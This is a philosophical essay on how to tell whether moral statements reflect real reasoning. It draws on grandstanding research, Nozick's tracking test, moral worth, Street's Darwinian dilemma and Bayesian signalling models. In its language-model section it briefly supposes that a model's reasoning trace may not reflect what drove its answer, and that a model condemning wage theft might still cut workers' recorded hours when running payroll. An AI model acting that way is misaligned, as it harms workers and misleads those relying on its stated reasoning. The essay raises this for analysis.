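# Moral signalling and moral reasoning: how to tell whether an agent's ethical statements track what is right

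## What is the difference between signalling a moral view and reasoning to one?

Moral signalling is making a moral statement that conveys something about the speaker, such as commitment to a norm, whether or not the speaker intends it. Moral reasoning is reaching or testing a moral judgement by identifying and weighing the considerations that bear on a case. Most moral talk involves some of each, since stating even a carefully reasoned conclusion in public tells the audience something about the speaker, and people who speak mainly to please an audience may still have thought about the question. A listener can have trouble telling which is which because both can produce the same words, and anyone who wants approval has an incentive to sound as if they have examined the question. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied this problem in people, and computer scientists now face it too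 because language models give ethical advice.

Suppose a warehouse manager has been editing time records so that the last twenty minutes of every shift go unpaid. The workers worked those minutes, their contracts entitle them to the money, and nobody asked for their consent. When this becomes known, four people in the office give their opinions on the staff message board.

Ruth writes that the deductions are theft and that she is ashamed to share a building with the manager. She believes this but hasn't looked into it, and she writes mostly because she wants the good opinion of people on the board. Owen writes that the deductions are theft because the six people above him did. Nadia spent an evening going through three months of time sheets and payslips. She considered the manager's explanation that the twenty minutes covered a break, but learned from the workers that there was no break.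 Then she also writes that the deductions are theft. Karl has thought about it for longer than any of them. He sincerely believes the manager did the right thing, and he expects to be disliked for saying so. He argues that the firm was close to shutting the site and the deductions kept forty people in work, and that a small loss for everyone is better than a ruinous loss for some.

Take it that Karl is wrong: the money belonged to the workers, and a manager who feared for the site could have told them so and asked. (A reader who sides with Karl can swap the verdicts, and the distinctions below will survive.) A listener can ask four things about each of these statements:

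- Is the speaker sincere, in the sense of believing what he or she has said?
- Is the statement correct?
- Did reasons produce it? That is, does the speaker hold the view because of facts that count for or against the act, such as the hours worked and the contract?
- Does the speaker act on it?

We can address the last question by extending the story another week. A lawyer asks the office staff to sign a letter supporting the workers' claim for back pay. Signing it will annoy the management. Meanwhile, Karl has a small team of his own and must record its hours. The table shows one way things might go, and two variations involving the same people.

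| Speaker | Verdict on the manager | Sincere? | Correct? | Produced by reasons? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, writing to be admired | Theft | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No, she does not sign |
| Ruth, had she privately seen nothing wrong | Theft | No | Yes | No | No |
| Owen, repeating the group | Theft | Yes, weakly | Yes | No | Signs once the others have |
| Nadia, after checking the records | Theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signs |
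| Nadia, had she feared for her job | Theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Karl, after long thought | Justified | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, he trims his own team's hours |

Both versions of Ruth make a true statement for show, while Karl reasons his way to a false one and sincerely believes it. His reasons were relevant, since forty jobs do matter, but he gave too little weight to the fact that the wages were not his manager's to spend. His row also shows why acting on a view and acting well need separate names, since he acts on his view and his team would be better off if he only professed it.

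### Motive and truth

Ruth and Nadia have the same verdict on the same act. The verdict is true because people worked, the firm owed them for it, and the manager kept the money. Ruth's wish to be admired is not one of those facts, so it cannot make the verdict false.

The philosophers most critical of using moral talk for self-promotion accept that claims made this way can be true. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke gave the subject its academic name in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), where grandstanding is, roughly, the use of public moral talk for self-promotion. In *Moralising to Impress* (2020), they write that "Grandstanders can speak the truth". Blog of the APA's *Moral grandstanding* (2017) adds that a grandstander may have evidence for the claim and is probably sincere in most cases. Fanciullo and Hill's *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?* gives two examples in which the speakers have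 the same motive but only one makes a true claim. A neo-Nazi tells his friends something vile and false about Jewish people to rise in their esteem, and an activist tells her friends something true about the injustices that Aboriginal peoples face for the same reason.

Sincerity can also vary while the motive stays the same. Fanciullo and Hill describe three people who change a profile picture in support of Black Lives Matter, largely because they want others to think well of them. The "whole-hearted" one believes in the cause. The "half-hearted" one has no strong view and is following a fashion. The "cold-hearted" one rejects the cause and wants to hide her real view. Fanciullo and Hill expect the whole-hearted person to be more likely to act on her words, and the half-hearted one to do little else for the movement if it requires sacrifice. That is a reasonable guess, but it comes from their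 analysis of the concept, not from measurement. The half-hearted case also shows that someone can be insincere without hiding a contrary belief. She can assert a moral claim without caring whether it is true, much as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether his factual claims are true.

Motive does matter to a listener in one respect. If Ruth would have written the same post even with the time sheets in order, because the board was angry and she wanted to join in, then the listener learns nothing new about the warehouse from it. Her statement is correct, but it does not track what is right. To do that, what she says would have to change when the morally relevant facts changed and stay the same when only the audience changed.

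Asking for arguments helps less than it seems to in telling people like Ruth from people like Nadia. In *Intellectual Virtue Signalling*, the philosopher Neil Levy grants that on social media a bare slogan is more likely to be a signal than a worked-out argument. But he also describes the "instant expert", who within days or hours of an invasion or an epidemic posts a long, well-informed thread about it, with links, partly to look clever. Such threads can be quite good, and readers may learn from them. So when a writer gives reasons, that alone doesn't show whether the reasons led them to the view or they went looking for reasons afterwards.

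### Mixed motives

The warehouse story is simplified because it gives each person one motive, while real people usually have several. Nadia, for example, might also enjoy being known as the one who checked. Tosi and Warmke allow for this with a threshold, which Fanciullo and Hill adopt. The wish for recognition need not be a speaker's only motive or even her strongest, but it must be strong enough that she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her. By that test, much honest and careful moral argument would count as grandstanding, because many honest and careful people like to be appreciated.

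Speakers can also be unaware of their own wish to look virtuous. Jordan and Rand (2020) proposed that people punish wrongdoers even when nobody is watching because they follow a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake. They tested this in anonymous online experiments, where participants' answers could not affect their reputations. Participants who had better opportunities to display their virtue in some other way reported less outrage at a moral violation. In an essay on virtue signalling, Levy infers from this result that signalling partly explains why people feel outrage, but that the outrage is still genuine. The inference is plausible, though the experiments relied on participants' reports of what they felt. In a newspaper article discussed in Language Log's *The term "virtue signaling" as virtue signaling*, Jordan and Rand say that the answer to whether a person is outraged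 or just virtue signalling is often "both".

The motive still matters. *Virtue Discounting*, a psychological study of how people judge good deeds done in public, distinguishes acting on principle, acting to show others what the norm is, and acting to improve one's reputation. Observers were more likely to suspect both kinds of signalling when the good deed was visible. They judged actors favourably if they seemed to be promoting a norm, but unfavourably if they seemed to lack principle and to be seeking a better reputation. If Nadia posts her findings so that other managers will think twice, she is signalling too, but few people would blame her for it.

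Outsiders have to guess at a mix of motives that the speaker may not know herself. Flowerree and Satta (2024), in *Moral Grandstanding and Norms of Moral Discourse*, argue that people generally cannot recognise grandstanding reliably and are typically unjustified in judging that others are doing it. They recommend attending to the reasons people state. Reviewing Tosi and Warmke's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Evan Westra asked how anyone can be confident about who is grandstanding, let alone about its effects on society, if the wish for recognition is unobservable, mixed with better motives and sometimes unconscious. It is often easier to make progress on whether the statement is correct, as Nadia found with the time sheets in the drawer.

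### How "virtue signalling" became an accusation

The suspicion is much older than the phrase. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* quotes Descartes's observation that indignation is more common among people who wish to appear virtuous than among those who are. Some scholars of religion used the phrase for displays of piety before it reached the newspapers.

The phrase "virtue signalling" became popular through the British journalist James Bartholomew. In April 2015 his *Spectator* column *Easy virtue* (Bartholomew 2015), which also ran under the headline *The awful rise of 'virtue signalling'*, began with posters in a Whole Foods shop that announced "values matter" and moved on to people who declare that they hate the *Daily Mail*. It contrasted people who say they hate Ukip, a right-wing British party, with people who visit the sick or give money to charity. By October, in *I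 invented 'virtue signalling'. Now it's taking over the world* (2015), he was claiming to have coined the phrase and stressing that the practice involves no effort or sacrifice. Levy says he did not invent it. Bartholomew was complaining mainly about conduct and vanity, because he thought people were getting moral credit for their words without doing anything to earn it.

The term "virtue signalling" soon became a way of dismissing people, mostly those on the left. For a 2019 Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman searched the news and found the term almost exclusively in attacks on views associated with the American left. He found no one in the media accusing Republicans of virtue signalling about deficit spending, although many complained that their words on the subject were empty. This was a quick search and not a count, and one of his readers replied with counterexamples, including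 a charge against Donald Trump over missile strikes on Syria. Researchers have also been wary of the term. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a psychological study, observes that people seem to use "virtue signaling" mostly as a derogatory term, and found virtually no empirical work that treated it as a distinct psychological construct. Westra reports in *Virtue signaling and moral progress* that Tosi and Warmke prefer "grandstanding" partly because they consider "virtue signaling" politically charged. Westra uses the popular term anyway because more people understand it.

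Levy reads the accusation of virtue signalling as a charge of hypocrisy and finds two versions of it. In one, the speaker's real concern is how she looks, whatever she says about the climate or animals. In the other, she lacks the virtue she is displaying, like a hoverfly that mimics a wasp. Ruth might be guilty of both, since she wrote to be admired and then did not sign the letter, but the workers would still be owed their twenty minutes. The accusation is useful in an argument because, as Levy points out, it moves attention from the claim to the person making it, which lets the accuser avoid answering the claim. Westra worries that people can use the label to silence legitimate moral concerns. Without the insult, virtue signalling is just moral signalling done to be thought well of, and a given instance may or may not be true, sincere or backed by action.

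### The same questions for a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its moral vocabulary from text. Training gradually adjusts the numbers in a network so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. The collection includes court judgments, advice columns, philosophy papers and many quarrels, so a network that predicts it well can continue a paragraph in Nadia's manner, or in Ruth's or Karl's. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. In one common version, people compare answers to the same question and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their marks, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers may also have a model rate the answers according to written principles. Many recent models write a reasoning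 trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The trace becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer. Asked about the warehouse, such a model might write out the contract terms, the missing minutes and the manager's story about a break, much as Nadia worked through the time sheets that evening.

The model is in a position somewhat like Ruth's, because raters' approval has helped to select what it says. But Ruth wants to be admired, while ratings can shape a model's answers even if the model wants nothing. Westra's definition of virtue signalling depends on the speaker's desire for status, so it may not apply to a model. A history of approval also doesn't show that the answers are bad, since raters may have preferred an answer because it was right.

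The four questions do not apply equally well to a model. Correctness carries over unchanged, since "it was theft" is true or false of the warehouse whoever or whatever says it. Sincerity is harder to apply because it presupposes that the model has a view to express, and whether models have beliefs in that sense is disputed. A more modest question is whether the statement agrees with what the model's other outputs and internal workings indicate about how it treats such cases. The question about reasons becomes one about causes, such as whether the unpaid minutes or the user's evident anger at the manager produced the verdict. A reasoning trace is some evidence, but it could list the right facts while the answer depended on something else, just as the instant expert's links could. The question about conduct increasingly applies, because more and more models now operate software as well as answer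 questions. A model that condemns wage theft in conversation might also run a payroll system with an instruction to bring labour costs down by Friday, and what it does to the time records is a separate fact from what it has written about wage theft.

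## What does it take for a moral statement to track what is right?

A moral statement that tracks what is right changes with the relevant facts, not with the audience or the wording. Tracking is therefore a pattern across cases, most of which never happen. A single verdict cannot show what it depended on, so a listener has to know or guess what the speaker would have said about other cases.

Suppose a scan shows that Mr Ellis, who is seventy-one and clear-headed, has inoperable cancer. His daughter begs the doctor not to tell him. The doctor asks three colleagues, separately, what to do. The top row of the table shows their answers. The other rows show how they would have answered if Mr Ellis's wishes or the doctor's politics had been different.

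| Mr Ellis's wishes | The doctor who is asking | Helen | Tom | Miriam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has asked to hear everything | A liberal, keen on full disclosure | Tell him | Tell him | Tell him |
| He has asked, calmly and repeatedly, not to hear it | The same liberal | Talk to the daughter | Tell him | Tell him |
| He has asked to hear everything | A conservative, keen on leaving it to families | Tell him | Talk to the daughter | Tell him |
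| He has asked, calmly and repeatedly, not to hear it | The same conservative | Talk to the daughter | Talk to the daughter | Tell him |

In the actual case, all three gave the same good advice. But Helen's advice depends on Mr Ellis's wishes, while Tom's depends on the doctor's politics. Miriam recommends disclosure whatever anybody wants, so her advice ignores Mr Ellis's wishes, even though her refusal to adapt to an audience could make her seem the most principled of the three. Like the doctor's politics, the wording of the question should not affect the advice, because Mr Ellis's situation is the same whether the doctor asks whether to "disclose the diagnosis" or "take away his hope".

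The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, looks for much the same pattern in language models. He calls an agent robust if its output stays the same when the input changes in a morally irrelevant way, and coherent if its judgements about relevantly different cases make sense together.

The table rests on the assumption that Mr Ellis's wishes matter and the doctor's politics do not, which is itself a moral claim. Someone who thinks families should decide such things would add the daughter's wishes to the list and rate Helen lower. Judging whether a speaker tracks what is right therefore requires some view about what is relevant. Facts about the audience are sometimes relevant too. If Mr Ellis were the listener, his convictions about death and family would affect what the doctor should say to him.

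Helen might also be following a proxy for what matters, such as a box on the admission form marked "wishes to be informed". Her advice would then match her patients' wishes until one of them ticked the wrong box. Only a case in which the form and a patient's wishes differ would reveal that she is relying on the form.

### Nozick's test and its limits

The idea has a precedent in the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, wanted beliefs to track facts, so that a person who knows something is not just right by luck. Baumann, in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, sets out his conditions. A person knows that p if and only if:

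1. p is true;
2. the person believes that p;
3. if p were not true, the person would not believe it (sensitivity);
4. if p were true, the person would believe it (often called adherence).

The "if" clauses cover only situations close to the actual one. Nozick also held the person's method fixed, to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill or dead, others would have told her he was well, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she found out by looking at him.

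Nozick then extended the idea from belief to action. *Meeting 7* (2019), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, reconstructs his view that someone's right action tracks rightness if she would not have done it had it been impermissible, and would have done it had it been mandatory. The second condition says "mandatory" rather than "permissible" because people often have several permissible options. A woman who gives to one good charity can still be tracking rightness even if she might as easily have given to another. To apply the test, we imagine changes in the ordinary facts that make an action right or wrong, as in the different versions of Mr Ellis's case, rather than what Nozick calls "some grand moral change in the universe".

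This test is harder to apply to basic moral principles, such as the principle that a competent adult's wish to hear his diagnosis counts in favour of telling him. Many philosophers think that such a principle, if it is true at all, is true in every possible case, just as seven is always prime. If so, there is no possible situation in which the principle is false and we could ask whether Helen would have stopped believing it. On the standard reading, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Clarke-Doane concludes in *Debunking Arguments* that beliefs in basic moral truths are therefore sensitive, but only vacuously. Someone who got the principle from an unreliable source would pass the test as easily as someone who had nursed the dying for thirty years.

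One could try to avoid this by also reasoning about impossible situations, but then nearly everybody fails. In Clarke-Doane's example, people would have gone on believing in chairs even if atoms arranged like a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, but this gives nobody a reason to doubt that they are sitting on one.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017) mentions that Nozick meant his analysis to cover necessary truths. Adherence rules out some lucky beliefs in such truths. The fortune-cookie believer might easily have opened a different cookie, and then she would not have believed the principle, although it would still have been true. But adherence does not rule out belief in a principle that someone was bound to absorb from her upbringing, whatever the principle's merits.

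So the test checks verdicts about cases, where the facts can vary, but mostly leaves the principles behind them unexamined. A person can apply a bad principle while responding closely to the facts that the principle treats as relevant. For example, Karl defended the warehouse deductions because they kept forty people in work, and he might well have condemned them if the site had been profitable. People have to check principles in other ways, mainly by comparing them with each other and with their judgements about cases. They can also ask a better judge, if they can solve the credentials problem of identifying one without already knowing the right answers. John Rawls hoped to solve it by describing competent judges without mentioning their verdicts.

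### Right answers and right reasons

Tom's advice was right by luck, and conduct can be too. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper is honest because it is good for business, and Kant denied that his honesty had any moral worth. If overcharging children became profitable, the shopkeeper would presumably overcharge them.

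A right action has moral worth when the person who did it deserves credit for it. *From duty for the right reasons* describes a morally worthy action as one that is right non-accidentally, and philosophers disagree about what makes it non-accidental. On Nomy Arpaly's and Julia Markovits's accounts, an action has moral worth if the person is moved by the considerations that make it right. For example, a doctor might tell Mr Ellis the truth because he wants to know and it is his life, without thinking about whether telling him is right.

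Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, as his upbringing has taught him. On her reading, Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Anyone who judged Huck by his moral statements would badly underestimate him.

Paulina Sliwa disagrees, arguing in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that a morally worthy action comes from a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that the action is right. Huck thinks his action is wrong, so on her account it lacks moral worth. Sliwa's account does better with people who rely on good advice. A junior doctor who cares about doing right, asks a wise colleague and follows the answer can earn full credit even if she couldn't explain why it was right. Arpaly and Markovits have more trouble crediting her, because the facts that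 make her action right may not be what motivates her.

In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Sinhababu (2024) denies that moral worth requires knowledge. In his example, two people text moral questions to a wise rabbi. The rabbi answers the first. The second gets a reply from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to give the answer the rabbi would have given. Only the first person comes to know what is right, but Sinhababu thinks both deserve equal credit for acting on the answers they received. In *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, Huang (2025) replies that such cases do not convincingly show that knowledge is unnecessary.

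A listener who wants evidence about what is right doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it is about how much credit each person deserves. The thief's correspondent may deserve as much praise as the rabbi's, but her answer is no evidence of what is right, because the thief would have typed whatever came into his head regardless of the facts.

Someone can get the right answer from a good source without understanding why it is right. Suppose Helen tells a junior doctor that Mr Ellis should hear the truth, and the doctor passes this on to Mr Ellis's daughter. He knows what to do, but if she asks why, he can only say that Helen said so. If he sees a patient next week who wants no news, he will have to ask Helen again or risk repeating the same answer. Alison Hills would say that he lacks moral understanding, which she distinguishes from moral knowledge. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing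 Right from Wrong* describes moral understanding, on Hills's account, as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions.

Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong. She finds Hills's account too narrow, objecting that it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. A doctor who has waited for her own scan result may have become better at seeing what a patient needs without becoming better at explaining it.

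On either account, the junior doctor's statements can track what is right as long as Helen's do and he keeps asking her. But the understanding is Helen's, and his statements stop tracking what is right when she goes on holiday. AI researchers make a similar distinction between moral performance (producing appropriate outputs for whatever reason) and moral competence (producing them on the basis of the relevant considerations).

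### What "right" could mean

"What is right" has not yet been defined, and philosophers understand it in at least three ways. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realists about value as those who think that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, meaning our desires, approvals and judgements about what is good or right. Realists can still agree that the doctor should tell Mr Ellis partly because he wants to know, and add that a wish like his would matter even if everyone thought otherwise. For a realist, tracking what is right means following truths that nobody's opinion created.

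Constructivists think that moral truth depends on the attitudes of the people it applies to. On one version that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her views until they fitted together. She can still be mistaken, for example if she thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment but her other views would lead her to give this up on reflection. Tracking what is right, on this version, means judging as one would in reflective equilibrium. The drawback is that different people may reach different conclusions there. If Karl's defence of the deductions survived all the reflection he could give it, then he did have a reason to trim his team's hours. Kantian constructivists try to avoid this result by arguing that the commitments of any rational agent lead to the same basic principles.

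Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, think that moral statements express attitudes or plans rather than describe moral facts. If a colleague says "you ought to tell him", an expressivist can still call her statement true, but in doing so he endorses the attitude it expresses. When he says that she tracks what is right, he means roughly that her attitudes vary with the features of a case that he thinks people should care about. On this view, calling someone a good moral judge is partly a moral endorsement.

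Realists, constructivists and expressivists could all accept the table about Mr Ellis, though they would disagree about why his wishes belong in it. Lazar tries to avoid that question when he evaluates language models. He asks whether a response is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. This makes sense for a society that disagrees about ethics, but it again makes the assessment depend partly on what the audience accepts, and where Huck grew up, returning Jim to his owner was well within the acceptable range.

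### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Moral realists have to explain how people could have come to believe moral truths that don't depend on what they think. Street argues that realists cannot give an explanation that fits with evolution.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced the content of people's evaluative judgements. Across cultures, people tend to think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on older and simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these later shaped the judgements people made in words. She does not suppose that anyone inherits a finished moral opinion, and she admits that the details are speculative.

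She then asks realists whether there is any relation between these evolutionary pressures and the independent moral truths.

Suppose realists say that natural selection's influence on our evaluative judgements has no relation to the evaluative truth. Then selection could have led us to true judgements only by chance, and so many different judgements are possible that the chance is tiny. Realists would have to accept that most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken. They might answer that people can reflect on their inherited tendencies and reject some of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence. But people can assess some of their evaluative judgements only by relying on others, and if selection distorted all of them, the ones they rely on are distorted too.

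Realists might say instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who could grasp moral truths did better than those who could not. Street calls this the tracking account. (Here natural selection did the tracking, whereas Helen's tracking concerns how her verdicts would vary.) It is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a rival, the adaptive link account, is better. On the rival account, parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the judgement was true.

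Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler because it doesn't assume independent moral truths. It explains more clearly how the judgements helped. A predator can eat a creature that fails to notice it, but it is hard to see what harm comes from failing to notice a moral truth of the kind many realists believe in. The adaptive link account also explains more, such as people's deep tendency to favour their own group. The tracking account cannot explain this tendency by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

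Street concludes that realists are wrong to put moral truth before values. In her account, creatures came to value things because valuing them aided survival, and moral truth depends on those values, so it is no coincidence that the two overlap.

Realists have replied in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, and that the dilemma therefore raises no new problem for them.

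Clarke-Doane's reply bears most directly on tracking. He argues that the evolutionary story gives us no reason to think that basic moral beliefs are insensitive, since basic moral truths could not have been false. Nor does it show that these beliefs are unsafe, meaning that people could easily have had false ones. If selection made it nearly inevitable that people would value their children, they could not easily have believed otherwise, and if that belief is true, it is true in every possible case. Clarke-Doane suggests that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe, though he is uncertain about this.

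His argument is good, but it shows only that our basic moral beliefs, if true, are not true by coincidence. Street imagines people who had evolved more like lions, with males who felt they should kill offspring that were not their own. A philosopher among them could defend that conviction in the same way. Clarke-Doane may have shown that evolution does not undermine moral beliefs, but he has not given a new reason to hold them.

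Street adds that any cause of our moral beliefs could raise a similar dilemma, if its influence was extensive enough and had a better explanation than that it tracked the truth. Approval is an obvious candidate. A woman who learned as a child to call things wrong when they made adults angry can ask whether the adults were reacting to cruelty and unfairness or only to noise. She is better placed to answer than someone asking the evolutionary question, because she may remember what the adults were angry about.

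### Does inaction show insincerity?

Suppose Mr Ellis's doctor agrees that she ought to tell him, and a week later she still hasn't. Whether this shows that she didn't mean it depends partly on whether sincere moral judgements have to motivate. Judgement internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. Externalists think that motivation also requires a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people have but someone might lack.

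The dispute centres on the amoralist, an imagined person who agrees that it is wrong to deceive patients, can explain why as well as anyone, and doesn't care at all. Externalists think such a person is plainly possible. Many internalists reply that he isn't really making a moral judgement. R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call wrong. Michael Smith defended a weaker internalism, on which a moral judgement motivates people insofar as they are practically rational. This allows for a doctor who knows she should speak to Mr Ellis but is so depressed that she feels no inclination to.

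Expressivists can easily explain why moral judgement motivates, because they take the judgement to be something like a plan. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes a related point about non-cognitivists, the wider group that includes expressivists. If they treat the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do, then answering it results in an intention. Realists can accept or deny that moral judgement motivates by itself. If they accept it, they need to explain why the doctor's judgement, which they take to be a belief about an independent fact, would be enough to move her to act.

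Even if internalists are right, inaction is often weak evidence of insincerity. They claim only that a sincere doctor has some motivation to act, and her dread of the daughter's anger may be stronger. Similarly, Nadia could sincerely condemn the deductions but be too afraid for her job to sign the letter. The doctor's inaction would be stronger evidence if she could speak to Mr Ellis without any harm to herself, yet did nothing and felt no regret. An internalist would then conclude that she was insincere, irrational or ill. An externalist would have to accept that she might be an amoralist, but could still reasonably suspect insincerity, since most people care at least a little about doing right.

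Conduct can mislead in other ways. Lazar points out that someone can be terrible at understanding reasons and still be disposed to do the right thing. Huck Finn sincerely believed he ought to turn Jim in, but couldn't do it when the chance came. Anyone who took inaction as proof of insincerity would wrongly conclude that he had never believed it.

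## What does a moral statement reveal when approval is at stake?

A listener who has heard only one statement can work out how much it tells her about the speaker by estimating two probabilities: how likely the speaker was to say this if her statements track what is right, and how likely she was to say it if she only displays whatever her audience approves of. Dividing the tracker's probability by the displayer's gives the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the listener then multiplies:

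odds that the speaker tracks, after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A hypothetical town is proud of its night shelter for homeless people, where thieves now beat and rob the people who sleep there. For the same money, the town could rent rooms where those people would be safer. But anyone who proposes closing the shelter sounds as if they want homeless people gone. Joan, a town councillor, knows nothing about the speaker she is listening to, so she starts with a probability of 0.5 that the speaker tracks what is right. The other probabilities in the table are illustrative.

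| What the speaker does | Probability if she tracks | Probability if she displays | Joan's new belief that she tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that homeless people deserve dignity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Doesn't say it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Says that the shelter should close | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Doesn't say it | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

Joan learns almost nothing from the remark about dignity, because displayers make it nearly as often as trackers do. Ten approved remarks on ten different subjects would raise her estimate that the speaker is a tracker to only about 0.63. Even that is probably too high, because it treats the remarks as independent, and someone who can please an audience once can probably do it ten times. A single correct but unpopular remark would raise her estimate much more.

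She also learns more from a missing platitude than from a spoken one, which helps to explain why people feel they have to speak. Tosi and Warmke (2021), in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*, observe that when many members of a group are repeating the same condemnation, silence can look like dissent or doubt, so even people who are unsure may join in. (If they join in because earlier speakers persuaded them, their agreement adds little independent evidence.)

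An unpopular remark is good evidence only if the speaker's own audience dislikes it. Suppose the speaker writes for readers who enjoy hearing that shelters are a waste of money, so a displayer would call for closure half the time. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.2, and Joan's belief rises only to 0.55. Levy similarly argues that people who accuse others of virtue signalling may be virtue signalling themselves, to a different audience.

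The 0.86 also depends on Joan knowing that the shelter is dangerous. If she doesn't, she can't tell a brave, true remark from a callous, false one, because some people would want the shelter closed even if it were safe.

### Why well-meaning people keep quiet

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury described how punishing offensive speech changes what that speech reveals about the speaker. The people most faithful to a community's values tend to be those who most want to stay in good standing with it. If the community excludes people who speak offensively, a listener who knows nothing else about someone who does so anyway has reason to think he is less likely to share its values. Her inference is reasonable and fair, but it gives faithful people a reason to keep quiet, and the more of them keep quiet, the sounder the inference becomes.

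Timur Kuran, another economist, had already called misstating one's wants under social pressure "preference falsification". He was interested in how a policy that many people privately dislike can last for years because few of them say so.

Loury's speakers want to be in good standing, but Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that information can be lost even if the speaker doesn't care what anyone thinks of her, as long as she wants people to listen to her in the future. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists oppose affirmative action too, so if she tells a policy maker what she thinks, he will find it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. If those subjects matter enough to her, she will recommend affirmative action. He then has no reason to believe her even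 when she recommends it sincerely.

A simplified version shows how the loss happens. Joan asks an adviser whether the shelter does more harm than good, which she initially gives a probability of 0.5. She knows that 90 per cent of advisers are well-meaning and know the answer, and that 10 per cent dislike homeless people and will say it does harm whatever the truth is. She can't check the answer afterwards. If an adviser says the shelter does harm, how strongly she should believe it depends on how many well-meaning advisers would say so if it were true.

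| Well-meaning advisers who say "it does harm" when it does | Joan's belief that it does harm, if the adviser says so | Her belief that it does harm, if the adviser denies it | Her belief that the adviser is well-meaning, if the adviser says it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One in ten | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If all the well-meaning advisers are honest, Joan hears "it does harm" from every adviser when it is true and from only a tenth of them when it is false. Hearing it should raise her belief from 0.5 to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. If the well-meaning advisers all avoid saying it, she hears it from the same tenth either way, and her belief stays at 0.5. She has not been fooled, because she is right that the answer doesn't depend on what the shelter does.

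The last column shows why the silence can sustain itself. When everyone is honest, Joan's confidence in a well-meaning adviser falls only from 0.90 to 0.82 if the adviser says that the shelter does harm. It falls further as more of the adviser's colleagues avoid saying so. Once they all avoid it, a well-meaning adviser who speaks up will lose her reputation completely and won't change Joan's mind.

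Morris's full model differs from this. The adviser may be mistaken, because her evidence is right more than half the time but not always. After the decision, everyone learns the truth, and the decision maker then makes a second decision on a new question with the same adviser. The well-meaning adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, while the biased one always wants to push him in one direction.

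In the second round, neither adviser has a reason to protect her reputation, so the well-meaning one reports her evidence and the biased one pushes her preferred view. The well-meaning adviser's influence depends on how much the decision maker trusts her. If evidence is right three times in four and he is 90 per cent sure that she is well-meaning, an unpopular report from her moves his belief from 0.50 to 0.70. If he is only 50 per cent sure, it moves him to 0.58. She cares about her reputation in the first round because of this difference in influence, not out of vanity.

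An honest adviser can lose trust by making an unpopular claim even if the decision maker later finds out that she was right. Suppose that in the first round well-meaning advisers report honestly and biased ones always make the unpopular claim. As before, there is a 90 per cent chance that an adviser is well-meaning, and her evidence is right three times in four. By Morris's formulas, the decision maker's trust in an adviser who makes the claim falls from 0.90 to 0.87 if she turns out to be right, and to 0.69 if she turns out to be wrong. An adviser who denies the claim gains full trust even if she is wrong, because only well-meaning advisers deny it in this version. So both kinds of adviser have a reason to deny the claim, whatever their evidence.

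Morris proves that the adviser conveys no information in the first round if the second decision matters enough compared with the first. Even a biased adviser stops trying to persuade, because a claim that well-meaning advisers never make would convince nobody and would reveal her bias. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium: listeners ignore what speakers say, so speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful. It can arise because the advice is cheap talk, meaning that a false statement carries no more direct penalty than a true one. The result holds only when the current decision matters relatively little.

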